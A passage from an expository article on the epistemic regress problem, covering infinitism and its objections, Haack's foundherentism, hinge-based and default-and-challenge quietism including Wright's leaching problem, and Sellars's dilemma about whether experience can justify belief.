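Arithmetic makes this reply plausible. Someone who can add has probably never considered the sum of 48,317 and 2, but is ready to believe that it is 48,319 if asked. A finite mind is ready to give an enormous number of such answers. But this readiness has a limit, because some numbers are too long to read in a lifetime. Klein can reply that people also acquire new ideas. He points out that science has often answered sceptical challenges with claims that nobody had considered before.

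Even if endless series of reasons are possible, it is hard to find one that justifies an ordinary belief. The foundationalist Carl Ginet asked infinitists for an example or a method of producing one. Mathematics can supply an endless series. There are at least ten prime numbers because there are at least eleven, there are at least eleven because there are at least twelve, and so on. No reason repeats, and anyone who can count can give the next one. But people believe that there are at least ten primes because they have listed ten or know Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many. That proof is finite, and it justifies every claim in the series.

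Steup thinks infinitists face a dilemma about availability. If they define it strictly, finite minds won't have enough reasons available. If they define it loosely, it is hard to see why justification should depend on reasons the person may never think of.

### The reductio: a chain for every claim and its denial

Another objection is that infinitism is absurd because it would justify every claim. Klein credits versions of it to I. T. Oakley and John Post. For any claim P, one reason is "Q, and if Q then P", where Q is any unrelated claim. A reason for that is "R, and if R then (Q, and if Q then P)", and so on without end. The same method produces an endless chain of reasons for the denial of P. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this the AC/DC objection, after the "affirmation chain" and the "denial chain".

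Klein replies that each reason in such a chain is longer than the last, so the reasons soon become too complicated for a person to understand, and therefore to use. But not all such chains get complicated quickly. Suppose someone wonders whether there is a ghost within a mile of their house. They could reason that there is at least one because there are at least two, at least two because there are at least three, and so on. They could also reason that there is none within a mile because there is none within two miles, none within two miles because there is none within three, and so on. Both chains are endless, neither repeats a reason, and every step is valid and easy to follow for as long as anyone would care to continue.

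An infinitist might answer that these chains assume what they are meant to prove. The encyclopedia's ban on circular reasoning excludes any reason equivalent to a conjunction containing the original claim, such as "Q, and if Q then P", which is equivalent to "Q and P". But any reason that entails P is equivalent to that reason together with P, so the ban would also exclude every deductive proof.

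A more promising reply is that the reasons in at least one chain are not objectively available, since it isn't at all probable that there are two ghosts within a mile. But this reply needs an account of what makes one claim more probable than another. If the answer is an endless chain of reasons, the objection applies again. If it is something else, such as what people have seen, that may be enough to justify beliefs without an endless chain. Andrew Cling raised a similar worry about anything infinitists add to exclude the unwanted chains.

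Tim Oakley returned to the objection in 2019 and concluded that it makes infinitism untenable unless someone finds a better defence. He argues that a definition of availability must be loose enough to make endless chains available but strict enough to exclude the artificial ones. Klein later defined a reason as available if there is a credible way to come to believe it, which seems too loose. Oakley suggests that this definition might even make Newton's physics justified for Aristotle.

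Klein can still say that an endless chain is necessary for justification but not sufficient, so the ghost chains would meet one requirement and fail others. That answers the objection but leaves infinitism an incomplete theory of justification, because the further requirements would distinguish good chains from bad ones.

### Aikin's mixed infinitism

Aikin's impure infinitism also requires that some beliefs in the chain have direct support. Someone who has lived in a house for thirty years without seeing a ghost has such support for the chain of reasons against ghosts, but not for the chain in favor of them. A foundationalist will ask why this experience isn't enough without the endless chain. Aikin answers that experience can mislead. He also needs to explain how to weigh one experience against another, since creaking floorboards might seem to support the chain in favor of ghosts.

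Aikin (2008), in *Meta-epistemology and the varieties of epistemic infinitism*, distinguishes three versions of the theory, and argues that the impure ones are easier to defend. "Strong" versions always require an endless chain, and "weak" ones do not. The single row for infinitism in the earlier table then becomes three:

| Version | Is basic support alone enough? | Is basic plus inferred support enough? | Is inferred support alone enough? |
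|---|---|---|---|
| Strong pure | No | Only if the chain is endless | Yes, in an endless chain |
| Strong impure, with experience required | No | Only if the chain is endless | No |
| Weak impure | Yes | Yes | Yes, in an endless chain |

A strong impure infinitist who requires experience gives almost the same answers as a foundherentist. Both deny that experience alone or beliefs alone can justify a belief, but they disagree about whether the supporting beliefs must form an endless chain or can support one another. A weak impure infinitist can accept every belief that a foundationalist counts as justified, and denies only that all justified beliefs must rest on basic ones. Likewise, according to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some versions of infinitism are consistent with foundationalism and some with coherentism.

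Klein may no longer belong in the first row. In a debate with Ginet, he accepted that a visual experience can partly justify a belief without further reasons, and claimed only that further reasons would justify it more. Steup objects that Klein concedes too much, because a person should need some evidence that their eyesight is reliable before the belief is justified at all. If Klein's concession stands, he and Ginet agree that the regress can stop at an experience, but disagree about how much justification the belief then has.

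## Foundherentism: experience and mutual support together

Susan Haack's *Evidence and Inquiry* (1993) gives an account of how experience and a person's reasons work together to justify beliefs, without requiring endless chains of reasons. She called her theory foundherentism because it combines the view of most foundationalists that experience helps to justify beliefs about the world with the coherentist view that beliefs can properly support one another. She therefore rejects the foundationalist's special class of beliefs that support others and get no support in return.

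Her argument against that class starts from concessions that many foundationalists already make. Some allow nonbasic beliefs to support one another, and Haack thinks it is then arbitrary to deny basic beliefs such support. Others allow that experience only partly justifies a basic belief, and she sees no reason why other beliefs shouldn't then raise or lower its justification. A foundationalist who makes both concessions has no good reason to say that support runs only one way. In a 2002 interview, Chen and Haack's *The Intellectual Journey of an Eminent Logician-Philosopher*, she describes a similar problem for coherentists who give extra weight to beliefs that come from experience. She says each side has moved towards the other and become unstable as a result.

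### Three measures of evidence

Haack defines justification in degrees. How justified a person is in believing something depends on how good their evidence for it is, and their evidence includes both experiences and other beliefs. She has three measures of how good it is:

1. *Supportiveness*: how well the experiences and other beliefs support the belief.
2. *Independent security*: how justified those other beliefs are, apart from any support they get from the belief in question.
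3. *Comprehensiveness*: how much of the relevant evidence the person has.

Tramel (2007), in *Haack's foundherentism is a foundationalism*, gives the example of someone who sees an animal rooting in the back yard and believes it is a groundhog. The evidence is supportive if the animal looks like a groundhog and the person believes groundhogs live nearby. It is more secure if they have grounds for that second belief besides this sighting. It is more comprehensive if they have also checked whether the animal might be something else.

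Supportiveness depends on more than logic. Haack (2001), in *Clues to the Puzzle of Scientific Evidence*, imagines a detective who believes that the murderer is left-handed and is either Smith or Jones, but also believes that both men are right-handed. These beliefs contradict one another, and in standard logic a contradiction entails everything, so they entail that Jones did it, that Smith did it and that aliens did it. But they are not good evidence for any of these claims.

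Haack instead ties supportiveness to how well the belief and the evidence fit into one explanation. The higher rate of lung cancer among smokers supports the claim that smoking causes the disease, and the support is much stronger if smoking also causes genetic damage linked to it. Evidence can also support a belief by explaining what is believed, as when a trough of low pressure supports the forecast that a hurricane will turn north. Haack admits that this kind of fit is "not easy to spell out", so her theory shares some of the vagueness of BonJour's account of coherence.

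More evidence doesn't always make a belief better justified, since the new evidence may count against it. Schachtman Law, a lawyer's blog, quotes Haack's later statement that more comprehensive evidence gives a conclusion more warrant only if the additional evidence is at least as favourable as the rest.

### A small crossword

Haack first thought of crosswords as a way to understand how beliefs could support one another without vicious circularity. The clues correspond to experiences and the entries to beliefs, and only the entries need justification.

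Consider a puzzle with three five-letter entries. The clue for the top row is "farm animal", the clue for the left-hand column is "home", and the clue for the third row is "opposite of over". The finished grid looks like this:

| H | O | R | S | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O | | | | |
| U | N | D | E | R |
| S | | | | |
| E | | | | |

Suppose the solver can think of only two farm animals that fit, HORSE and SHEEP, and only two homes, HOUSE and SHACK. The crossing doesn't help yet, because HORSE and HOUSE share a first letter, and so do SHEEP and SHACK. But the answer to the third clue is almost certainly UNDER, which makes U the third letter of the left-hand column. That letter fits HOUSE and excludes SHACK, and HOUSE then excludes SHEEP.

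HOUSE is now a reason for HORSE, so the solver has to ask how secure HOUSE is apart from HORSE. If they imagine rubbing out HORSE, HOUSE still fits its clue and crosses UNDER correctly. If they imagine rubbing out HOUSE as well, UNDER still fits its clue. The solver then has nothing further to ask, and HORSE has never counted as a reason for itself.

The same test gives a different result for HOUSE. If the solver rubs out HOUSE, HORSE is supported only by its own clue, which fits SHEEP equally well. So HORSE does not yet support HOUSE. Becoming confident of HORSE because of HOUSE and then more confident of HOUSE because of HORSE would be the double counting that Demski warned against.

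Support can still run both ways if each entry has some security of its own. If a fourth entry with the clue "mistake" runs down the right-hand side, ERROR fits the clue and crosses both HORSE and UNDER, while SHEEP would not fit with ERROR. HORSE is then fairly secure without HOUSE, so it can support HOUSE while HOUSE continues to support HORSE.

The four entries also form a loop. A solver who asks what supports HORSE, then HOUSE, then UNDER, then ERROR could arrive back at HORSE. To avoid this, they must set aside every entry they have already asked about, not just the latest one. Each question then leaves fewer entries to appeal to, so the solver eventually has to rely on the clues.

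### States and contents

Unlike a crossword clue, an experience is not made of words. Karl Popper argued that experience therefore cannot justify anything, since only statements have logical relations. If he is right, seeing a black swan has no bearing on whether it is reasonable to reject the claim that all swans are white. Haack finds this wildly implausible and attributes it to Popper's assumption that justification is purely a matter of logic.

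Her alternative relies on a distinction between two senses of "belief". A belief can be a state that a person is in, which has causes, or the content of that state, which can entail or contradict other contents. Haack needs the state because a person's justification depends on why they believe something, as Turri's jurors show. She also needs the content because knowing what caused a belief is not enough to judge whether the evidence for it is good.

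Her method therefore has two steps:

1. Find the states that cause, sustain or weaken the belief, including perceptions, memories and other beliefs. She calls these the person's *S-evidence*, for "state".
2. List the corresponding propositions, which are the person's *C-evidence*, for "content", and apply the three measures to them.

A belief corresponds to the proposition the person believes. An experience corresponds to the proposition that the person is having it, for example that they are in the state that a nearby, well-lit rabbit would produce in a normal observer. This proposition is always true, because the person is in that state. They don't have to believe it, so they need no reason for it. The evidence can therefore end in experience rather than in a basic belief.

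BonJour objected that Haack stipulates which proposition goes with an experience, but doesn't explain how the experience makes that proposition available as evidence. A later section discusses whether experiences can support beliefs at all. Her descriptions of experiences might also seem to make justification too easy. In *Reply to BonJour*, Haack (1997) considers someone who believes that Trixie, the Queen Mother's female corgi, is in the room. His experience is the kind a normal observer would have when looking at that dog, but he also needs to be able to recognise Trixie. If he believes with little reason that he can, his evidence is less secure, and if he has no view about it, his evidence is less comprehensive.

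These descriptions assume that people normally perceive the things around them. If a demon were deceiving everyone, Haack's three measures would not indicate truth. She accepts this because she thinks nothing could indicate truth then, and she regards the demon as an idle hypothesis. Christias (2015), in *A Critical Examination of BonJour's, Haack's, and Dancy's Theory of Empirical Justification*, replies that she needs to give some reason to think her standards lead to truth, and that her theory, like its rivals, ends in scepticism when she tries to give one.

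### Where the theory falls in the table

The earlier table gave foundherentists a "no" for inferred support alone, and Haack states this verdict most clearly. She says that mutual support alone cannot justify beliefs about the world. BonJour took her to mean that coherent beliefs give one another no support at all, and she corrected him. The crossword entries HORSE and HOUSE fit each other even if somebody made them both up, but without clues there is no reason to write in either.

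Foundherentism accepts experience and inference together as justifiers, but it does not require every belief to have an experience of its own. Haack compares some scientific claims to a clump of crossword entries that share one clue. *Susan Haack's Foundherentist Theory of Empirical Justification*, a set of University of Colorado lecture notes, extends the comparison to a massive puzzle in which only one entry has a clue, and concludes that Haack's account does not settle whether such a system of beliefs could be justified.

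The "no" for experience alone needs qualifying. Haack calls experience relevant but not sufficient, and does not assume that any class of claims is "fully warranted by experience alone". Seeing a glass of water partly warrants the belief that it is water, though a chemical test might show otherwise. But she also says that experience and reasons contribute in different proportions for different claims, which leaves room for an unusual claim that experience alone justifies. The University of Colorado notes suggest a belief about one's own present sensation, which may have no support from any other belief. Every entry in a crossword crosses another, so the crossword analogy suggests that such a belief would not be justified, but the analogy may be misleading here. Haack's considered view seems to be that experience and other beliefs both contribute, and that neither is usually enough alone.

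The table also covers what is enough for justification, but Haack's measures yield degrees, so a foundherentist needs a cut-off before giving any verdict. The foundherentism row covers only beliefs about the world. Haack said in the interview with Chen that she did not yet have a comparably detailed account of how people know truths of logic.

### Whether this is weak foundationalism

BonJour suspected that foundherentism was a kind of weak foundationalism, the view that basic beliefs start with a little justification and coherence raises it. A weak foundationalist can allow nonbasic beliefs to strengthen basic ones by passing on support from other basic beliefs. Haack denies that mutual support is enough without experience, so BonJour asked where nonbasic beliefs could get the support they pass on, if not from basic beliefs.

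Haack nicknamed this position "feeble foundationalism" and replied that it has no good way to say which beliefs are basic. If they are the beliefs that experience justifies initially, before other beliefs strengthen them, then it is arbitrary to ignore a person's other beliefs at the start and count them later. Nobody could believe that there is a dog in the room without having other beliefs about dogs.

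If basic beliefs are instead those that experience supports directly, then beliefs of almost any kind could be basic. For example, what a physicist sees in a bubble chamber, a device that makes particle tracks visible, may prompt a belief about what electrons are made of. Haack doubts that any belief rests only on other beliefs, because people also have dim memories of what they once saw or read.

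Tramel is willing to grant that experience directly supports every justified belief, but concludes that every justified belief is then basic. He imagines that Descartes had a sister, Lisa, who thought her only justified belief was that she existed. Lisa would have no nonbasic beliefs, but she would still be a foundationalist. For Tramel, a theory is foundationalist if every line of reasons ends in beliefs that have some justification that doesn't come from other beliefs, even if other beliefs add to it. He finds no argument in Haack for her stricter definition, on which nonbasic beliefs never support basic ones.

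On Tramel's definition, the dispute depends on whether experience gives a belief any justification independent of other beliefs. He infers that it must, because Haack says that beliefs cannot justify one another without experience. But this doesn't follow if experience and other beliefs support a belief only jointly. A rectangle has no area without a width, yet no part of its area comes from its width alone. Similarly, every belief might need experience while none had any justification apart from other beliefs. Ryan, in *The Foundherentist View of Justification by Experience*, defends the combination Haack wants, in which no belief is basic in the foundationalist's sense and all beliefs get their justification from experience.

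Haack's examples make this defence harder. The clue "farm animal" makes HORSE somewhat plausible before the solver has filled in anything else, and seeing a glass of water seems to give some warrant in the same way. If so, Tramel is right by his definition. Haack's point about the dog doesn't answer him because, as Howard-Snyder argued, a belief may depend on other beliefs for its existence but not for its justification. A foundherentist who wants a separate theory has to say that even the first support from experience depends on other beliefs.

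### No common scale

Haack has to explain how to combine her three measures, because they can conflict. One theory may have strong support from insecure reasons, while its rival has weaker support from very secure ones. A theory that does better on all three measures is better justified, but Haack accepts that when the measures conflict, there may be no way to rank the two.

This is tolerable when people compare theories, since careful scientists often can't say which of two theories has the better evidence. It is more of a problem when they ask whether a belief is justified at all. A foundherentist could set a minimum for each measure, but then a belief that did very well on two and narrowly missed the third would not be justified. Any more flexible rule would have to weigh the measures against one another.

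Haack argues that probability cannot provide a single scale of warrant, because the probabilities of a claim and its denial must add up to one even when there is too little evidence to warrant either. For example, scientists now believe that abnormally folded proteins cause mad-cow disease, but before anyone understood that the folding of large molecules mattered, nobody had any warrant for believing or denying this. A defender of probability could give the claim and its denial a probability of one half each and record separately how much evidence those figures rest on. That record would serve much the same purpose as Haack's comprehensiveness, so there would still be more than one scale.

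## Quietism: declining the demand for justification

Foundationalists, coherentists, infinitists and foundherentists all try to say what would meet the demand that a belief be justified. Quietists decline the demand, at least for some beliefs. "Quietism" is not a standard name for a theory of the structure of justification, and it could mean any of three things here:

1. Offering no theory of justification, and trying to show that the regress only looks like a problem.
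2. Holding that some commitments fall outside justification altogether, so that it makes no sense to call them justified or unjustified.
3. Holding that a belief is in order until there is a reason to doubt it.

The nearest established name for quietism, in the sense of exempting some commitments from justification, is *positism*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on scepticism uses it for the view that chains of reasons end in beliefs that nothing justifies but that people have to hold anyway. Comesaña and Klein (2026), in *Notes to Skepticism*, trace the name to a 2005 work by James Van Cleve.

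Sceptics accept the demand for justification and conclude that nobody meets it. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, the sceptical regress argument starts from the principle that only beliefs based on reasons can justify other beliefs, and applies it to every belief. Suppose someone asks the man outside the bank why he thinks phones are usually right about dates, and he has no answer. The sceptic concludes that he isn't justified in believing that the bank is closed. A philosopher who thinks beliefs are in order until challenged will say that nobody has given the man a reason to distrust his phone. A philosopher who exempts some commitments can agree that the man needs a reason to trust his phone, but will deny that he needs one to think there are physical objects. A philosopher who offers no theory will ask why anyone thought the principle applied to every belief at once.

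### What must stand fast

Most modern quietists start from *On Certainty*, a set of notes that Ludwig Wittgenstein wrote in the last eighteen months of his life. He was responding to G. E. Moore, who had claimed to know with certainty, for example, that he had hands and that the earth had existed for many years. Wittgenstein agreed that these things were beyond doubt, but he denied that Moore knew them. He thought that a person who claims to know something should be ready to give grounds for it, and Moore had none more certain than the claims themselves. For example, someone who looks at their hands in ordinary circumstances learns more about whether their eyes are working than about whether they have hands.

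Doubt also depends on things that nobody is doubting. Someone who seriously doubted that this was their hand should also doubt whether they knew what the word "hand" meant, and then they could no longer state the doubt. Wittgenstein wrote, "If I want the door to turn, the hinges must stay put." He meant that checking anything requires leaving some things unchecked, not that people are too busy to check everything. A historian can check a story about Napoleon, but not whether every report about Napoleon is forged or hallucinated, because there would be nothing left to check against.

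A hinge in one situation may be an ordinary belief in another. Someone who wakes up in hospital after an explosion may sensibly check whether they still have both hands. Hinges can also change over time. When Wittgenstein was writing, people took for granted that nobody had been to the moon.

Wright (2004), in *Hinge Propositions and the Serenity Prayer*, sorts the very different examples in *On Certainty* into three groups. One group contains claims that people protect against contrary evidence. If they count thirteen satsumas and seven bananas in a bowl and then count twenty-one pieces of fruit altogether, they conclude that they miscounted, not that thirteen and seven make twenty-one. Another group contains claims with so much evidence behind them that a person who doubted them could hardly trust any evidence. Someone who was wrong about their own name, for example, would have to be wrong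 about a great deal else.

The last group, which he calls "proper hinges", includes the claims that the earth exists and that it has existed for many years. Nothing people observe seems to count as evidence for or against these. If a friend in New York says on the phone that his trees are in bud, this is evidence about the trees, but it doesn't make anyone more certain that the earth exists. People do have plenty of evidence about their own names, so only proper hinges clearly end a chain of reasons with no further reasons to support them.

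### Hinges as ways of acting

In *The Animal in Epistemology* (2016), Danièle Moyal-Sharrock describes hinges not as beliefs but as ways of acting, like reaching for a towel without wondering whether it is there. When philosophers put this certainty into words, as in "I have a body", the result looks like a factual claim. On her view it is a rule that makes factual claims possible, like "this is what we call a hand". Rules are neither true nor false, so nobody can doubt them or give evidence for them. The regress therefore ends at hinges because it makes no logical sense to ask what justifies them.

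Michael Williams argues that whatever lies at the base must be able to agree or conflict with the beliefs that rest on it, which only something true or false can do. She replies that rules have logical relations to beliefs too. Nobody could conclude that a blurred photograph shows a hand without already following the rule for what to call a hand. This is a good reply, but it shows only that the rule makes the belief possible. Something else, such as the look of the photograph, has to make the belief reasonable. So she explains where justification stops, but not what justifies the first belief above the hinges.

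Wright raises a different difficulty. The purpose of inquiry is to find out what is true, and rules of evidence might serve that purpose badly. The rules of a game can't be wrong if the game has no purpose beyond itself. And even if "the earth has existed for many years" works as a rule of evidence, it still sounds like a statement that could be false.

Moyal-Sharrock would answer that one sentence can express two different things. "The world has existed for more than five minutes" might make a factual claim in a science-fiction film, but nobody in real life can use it to make one. Whether that is so depends on what gives sentences their meaning. In his later work Wittgenstein thought that nothing outside people's use of language does, and on that view it is hard even to say how all our rules of evidence could be mistaken. Wright leaves the question open. Many people think they understand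 the sceptic's worry, so he looks for an answer that does not depend on calling it meaningless.

### No thesis at all

In *Wittgenstein's On Certainty as pyrrhonism in action*, Duncan Pritchard (2019) suggests that Wittgenstein may not have been defending any view. Pritchard compares the notes to the practice of the ancient sceptics, who set opposing arguments against each other until they suspended judgment. On his reading, those sceptics went on inquiring (*skepsis* means inquiry) rather than concluding that knowledge was impossible. If Wittgenstein was doing something similar, it is not surprising that some of his remarks contradict others.

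This is quietism in the sense that it offers no theory, but Pritchard distinguishes it from an "austere" quietism that would give up philosophy as useless. Wittgenstein thought that philosophers create their own problems, but that careful attention to examples can make those problems go away. The relief is never complete, because a person who has felt the force of a sceptical argument can't go back to never having thought about it. Pritchard recommends this reading as fruitful even if Wittgenstein did not intend it. This quietism has no row in the table of theories because it answers none of the table's questions.

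Pritchard defends a positive view in his half of Moyal-Sharrock and Pritchard's *Wittgenstein on Knowledge and Certainty* (2024). He argues that nobody can evaluate all their commitments at once, because every evaluation takes something for granted. He thinks a single "über hinge commitment" underlies the particular hinges. This is a person's certainty, held for no reason, that their picture of the world is broadly right. His view is therefore quietism about one very general commitment. He and Moyal-Sharrock disagree about whether hinges can be true or false, but they agree that hinges are neither known nor based on reasons.

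Pritchard also explains why a quietist can't just say that nobody really doubts such things. P. F. Strawson took roughly this line, arguing that human nature makes some commitments unavoidable and sceptical arguments therefore idle. Pritchard answers that the modern sceptical problem is a paradox, a set of claims that each seem true but can't all be true, so it remains a problem even if nobody believes the sceptic's conclusion. Likewise, someone who is certain that they have justified beliefs still has to say which step of the regress argument goes wrong.

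### Trust without evidence

Crispin Wright concedes more to the sceptic. He calls a claim a *cornerstone* for a group of beliefs if a person without warrant for the claim could have no warrant for any belief in the group. *Warrant for nothing* (Wright 2004) describes a "Cartesian" type of sceptical argument, whose cornerstone is the claim that a person is not in something like a lifelong, coherent dream. The sceptic argues that nobody has any warrant for this claim. Wright allows that we may have no evidence for it, but thinks we can still be warranted in trusting that it is true. He calls this kind of warrant *entitlement*.

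Suppose he counts the books on a shelf in his office and gets twenty-six. He is relying on his eyes and his memory, and on the books not popping in and out of existence while he counts. He could have his eyes tested, but he would then be relying on the test. Wright says that a person is entitled to trust a presupposition of an inquiry when two conditions hold:

- there is no evidence against it;
- anyone who accepted a duty to justify it would have to justify the presuppositions of that justification too, and so on without end.

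Wright uses the regress differently from the sceptic. No inquirer could justify every presupposition in advance, so he concludes that responsible inquiry can't require it. A person needs to worry only about the presuppositions they have a specific reason to question.

Wright points out that the definition does not cover proper hinges. Trying to justify the claim that there is a material world does not lead to an endless series of checks, because nobody knows how to begin. He suggests extending the idea to them because, without proper hinges, a person could have no beliefs about the past, the laws of nature or anything else beyond their immediate awareness, and so could not reason about what to do. He admits that this extension still needs a full argument.

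Wright's view is a theory of justification, or at least of warrant, in which warrant can come from evidence or from entitlement. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thinks that a person is entitled to *accept* a cornerstone but not to believe it, since he is willing to reserve "belief" for attitudes based on evidence. Accepting a claim means acting and reasoning roughly as someone who believed it would. Wright says that entitlement has "no direct connection with the likelihood" that the claim is true, so entitlement may not count as justification if justification must be a guide to truth.

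### Default and challenge

Michael Williams objects to the Prior Grounding conception, on which a belief is justified only if the person already has grounds for it. He thinks the sceptic's trilemma depends on it. His alternative is a "default and challenge" conception. Janvid (2010) explains that Williams reverses the burden of proof in some situations, so that some beliefs have a default status and anyone who questions them must give a reason. These beliefs aren't certain, and they can lose this status. The man outside the bank doesn't have to defend his belief that his phone is right just because someone asks how he knows. But if someone points out that the phone showed the wrong date yesterday, he needs to check a calendar.

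Williams also thinks that what people may take for granted depends on what they are doing. Historians have to assume that the earth existed in the past and that not every document is a forgery, because otherwise there would be no history to study. He denies that a belief has any epistemic standing just because of its subject matter. Traditional foundationalists think that beliefs about one's own experience are always more basic than beliefs about physical objects, but Williams thinks a psychologist may reason from beliefs about physical objects to beliefs about experience.

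This is quietism in the sense that beliefs are acceptable until challenged, and it is a theory of justification. Ziobrowski, in *Struktury uzasadniania. Część III. Kontekstualizm*, treats it as an account of the structure of justification, but doubts whether it shows what that structure *ought* to be. Pritchard objects that it concedes too much to the sceptic. If each inquiry has its own assumptions, the sceptic's inquiry can have them too, and Williams does accept that knowledge of the world is impossible "under the conditions of philosophical reflection". Pritchard thinks people can't change Wittgenstein's hinges by taking up a new subject.

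The row for quietism in the earlier table fits Williams best. The other two positions give different answers to its questions:

| Position | Is basic support alone enough? | Is basic plus inferred support enough? | Is inferred support alone enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moyal-Sharrock | Does not apply to hinges | Yes, with hinges in place | No |
| Wright | For trust, but not for belief | Yes, with entitlement to the cornerstones | No |
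| Williams | Yes, until there is a reason for doubt | Yes | Left open |

### Garbage foundationalism

Hasan calls the view that unjustified beliefs can justify others "garbage foundationalism." His example of a man who thinks aliens have abducted everyone over six feet tall shows how easily beliefs could then be justified. He compares the mistake to thinking that an argument's conclusion must be true because its steps are valid.

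As *Circular Reasoning* notes, mathematicians can reason from unproved axioms because their results are conditional, and people check whether the axioms hold when they apply the results to a particular case. A quietist who says that the bank is closed is not making a conditional claim, so the comparison with mathematics does not support quietism.

The objection is decisive against anyone who would let just any unjustified belief support others, but none of these philosophers would. Moyal-Sharrock can say the man's claim about aliens is an ordinary belief, which needs evidence like any other. Wright can say that no inquiry depends on it and that there is evidence against it. Williams can say there are obvious reasons to doubt it. Hasan himself mentions Wright's theory separately, as one that requires a starting point to have some good standing other than justification. The objection does show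 that quietists need some way to tell good starting points from bad ones.

### Which starting points are allowed

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two ways in which positists choose starting points. Relativistic positists accept whatever a society takes for granted at a given time, which would allow the belief about aliens in any society where everybody took it for granted. Non-relativistic positists, among whom the encyclopedia includes Wright, accept only what people must presuppose in order to justify anything at all.

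A sceptic will object to both groups that being unable to do without an assumption doesn't make it acceptable. Wright's best reply is that an inquirer can't be at fault for failing to do something that no inquirer could do. This answers the charge of irresponsibility, but it gives no reason to think that the assumption is true. Foundationalists are better placed, at least when they can point to a ground such as a headache. Wright also worries that his account may be too permissive. It might entitle people to accept the existence of God as readily as the existence of the past, or to believe that their own mind is the only one as readily as that other minds exist.

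Williams faces the same question. Cíntora and Ornelas (2013), in *Trading one Kind of Dogmatism for Another*, argue that his default entitlements are arbitrary stipulations. He can reply that defaults, unlike stipulations, are open to challenge, but the same difficulty then arises over what counts as a challenge.

Suppose someone believes, for no reason, that the number of stars is even, and a challenger objects that they have no evidence. If that is a good enough reason for doubt, then the man outside the bank loses his justification as soon as he has nothing more to say about phones, and the old demand for justification returns. If it isn't, the belief about the stars is justified until somebody finds evidence that the number is odd. Williams could look for a more specific reason for doubt, such as the fact that a guess between two answers is wrong about half the time. That seems right,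 but it makes the belief's standing depend on how the person came to hold it, much as it does for reliabilists like Goldman.

### The leaching problem

Wright himself raised one of the main objections to his theory, which philosophers call the leaching problem. If people merely trust that there is a material world, perhaps they also merely trust everything they believe about material things. He compared this lack of evidence to "rising damp", which spreads upwards from the foundations of a house.

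Moretti and Wright (2022), in *Epistemic entitlement, epistemic risk and leaching*, state it in terms of risk. They say that a person runs a significant risk in accepting a claim if they neither know it nor have evidence that on balance favours it. Let *C* be the claim that there is a material world and *P* the claim that there is a hand in front of one's face. The problem is then that these three claims seem to be inconsistent:

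1. If we run a significant risk in accepting *C*, we run a significant risk in accepting *P*.
2. We run a significant risk in accepting *C*.
3. We know *P*.

Wright is committed to the second claim, because he concedes that there is no evidence for *C*, and he wants to keep the third. In 2004 he therefore rejected the first. If there is a material world and our eyes work properly in it, then seeing a hand gives us knowledge that it is there, and accepting *P* is not a risk. But we lose the right to say that we *know* that we know it, and are only entitled to suppose that we do.

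This reply is coherent, but a sceptic may be content with it, because someone who asks whether their beliefs are justified learns only that they are justified if the world is as they suppose. *Epistemic entitlement and the leaching problem* argues that the objection remains unresolved.

Probability makes it easier to see why. *P* can't be true unless *C* is, so *P* can't be more probable than *C*:

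Pr(*P*) ≤ Pr(*C*)

If the probability of *C* is no higher than one half, the probability that there is a hand in front of you is no higher than one half either, however clearly you seem to see it. Wright therefore needs *C* to be highly probable without any evidence for it, but entitlement does not make it so if entitlement has no direct connection with likely truth.

Moretti and Wright question whether risk is always a matter of probability. On one alternative, due to Pritchard, the risk in accepting a claim depends on how different the world would have to be for the claim to be false. If there is a material world much like the one we think we see, a world without matter would be extremely different, and accepting *C* carries little risk. A sceptic who insists that the risk is high in this sense is assuming, without justification, that the world is not as we think. But we have no independent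 evidence that the risk is low, so neither side has a proof.

*Entitlement, Leaching and Counter-Closure* argues that Wright and his critics wrongly thought that the problem depended on a closure principle, on which a person's warrant for a claim extends to whatever they deduce from it. That principle creates a different problem for Wright, known as alchemy. Someone could look at their hand, deduce that there is a material world, and so turn their mere trust in a material world into a belief based on evidence.

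Other quietists can avoid leaching, but only by defending the more disputed parts of their views. Moyal-Sharrock holds that relying on a hinge carries no risk, because a hinge can't be false. Williams thinks default beliefs are already justified, so they have no weaker status to pass on to the beliefs that rest on them. If Cíntora and Ornelas are right that these defaults are only stipulations, Williams has the same problem as Wright.

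## Can experience justify a belief without help from other beliefs?

Most foundationalists end the regress at experiences, which need no justification themselves. The American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars gave the best-known argument that experiences cannot end it.

### Sellars's dilemma

An experience either has content, as a belief does, or it doesn't. Suppose someone looks at a red wall and their experience has the content *that the wall is red*. This content could be false, so they seem to need a reason to accept it, and the regress continues. If the experience is instead only a sensation with no such content, it is hard to see how it could support the belief that the wall is red, because nothing follows from a sensation.

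Howard-Snyder objects to the claim that any state with content needs justification by pointing out that desires have content too. Someone who wants it to be sunny doesn't need evidence that it is. He thinks that only a state that commits a person to the truth of something needs justification, and he argues that experiences don't do this. A straight stick in water looks bent even to people who know it is straight. If its looking bent committed them to its being bent, they would feel the discomfort of someone who notices that they hold contradictory beliefs, but they don't.

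This reply creates a difficulty for phenomenal conservatives, who have to explain why a seeming justifies a belief when a fear or desire with the same content doesn't. They usually answer that seemings have a special force, which Huemer calls "assertive", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Howard-Snyder uses the same word for the states that do need justification. The two may mean different things by it, since a stick in water can look bent to someone who isn't committed to its being bent. But phenomenal conservatives still have to explain how this force gives anyone a reason for belief.

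Other foundationalists accept that experiences have no content of this kind. Critics then ask why a pain in the shin should justify the belief that one's shin hurts rather than a belief about the price of rice in China. Howard-Snyder answers that the pain makes the belief about the shin extremely likely to be true, but not the belief about rice. Donald Davidson objected that sensations only cause beliefs, and that the cause of a belief doesn't show that it is justified. Howard-Snyder agrees that causing a belief is not enough, and adds that the experience must meet some further condition, such as making the belief likely. John McDowell requires a reason to be something a person can put into words, but "the pain I feel in my right shin" seems to meet that requirement.

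These replies work well for beliefs about our own pains but are less convincing for beliefs about the color of a wall. This is because a wall that looks red is likely to be red only if the lighting is usually normal, and a person might have no idea whether it is.

### BonJour's argument against basic beliefs

BonJour's early argument against basic beliefs demands that the person have a reason to think that such conditions hold. Its steps are as follows, where *F* is the feature that is supposed to make a belief basic, such as coming from clear vision:

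1. *F* can justify the belief only if beliefs with *F* are likely to be true.
2. So the person must be justified in believing that this belief has *F*, and that beliefs with *F* are likely to be true.
3. These two beliefs are the premises of an argument for the original belief.
4. So the original belief depends on other beliefs and is not basic.

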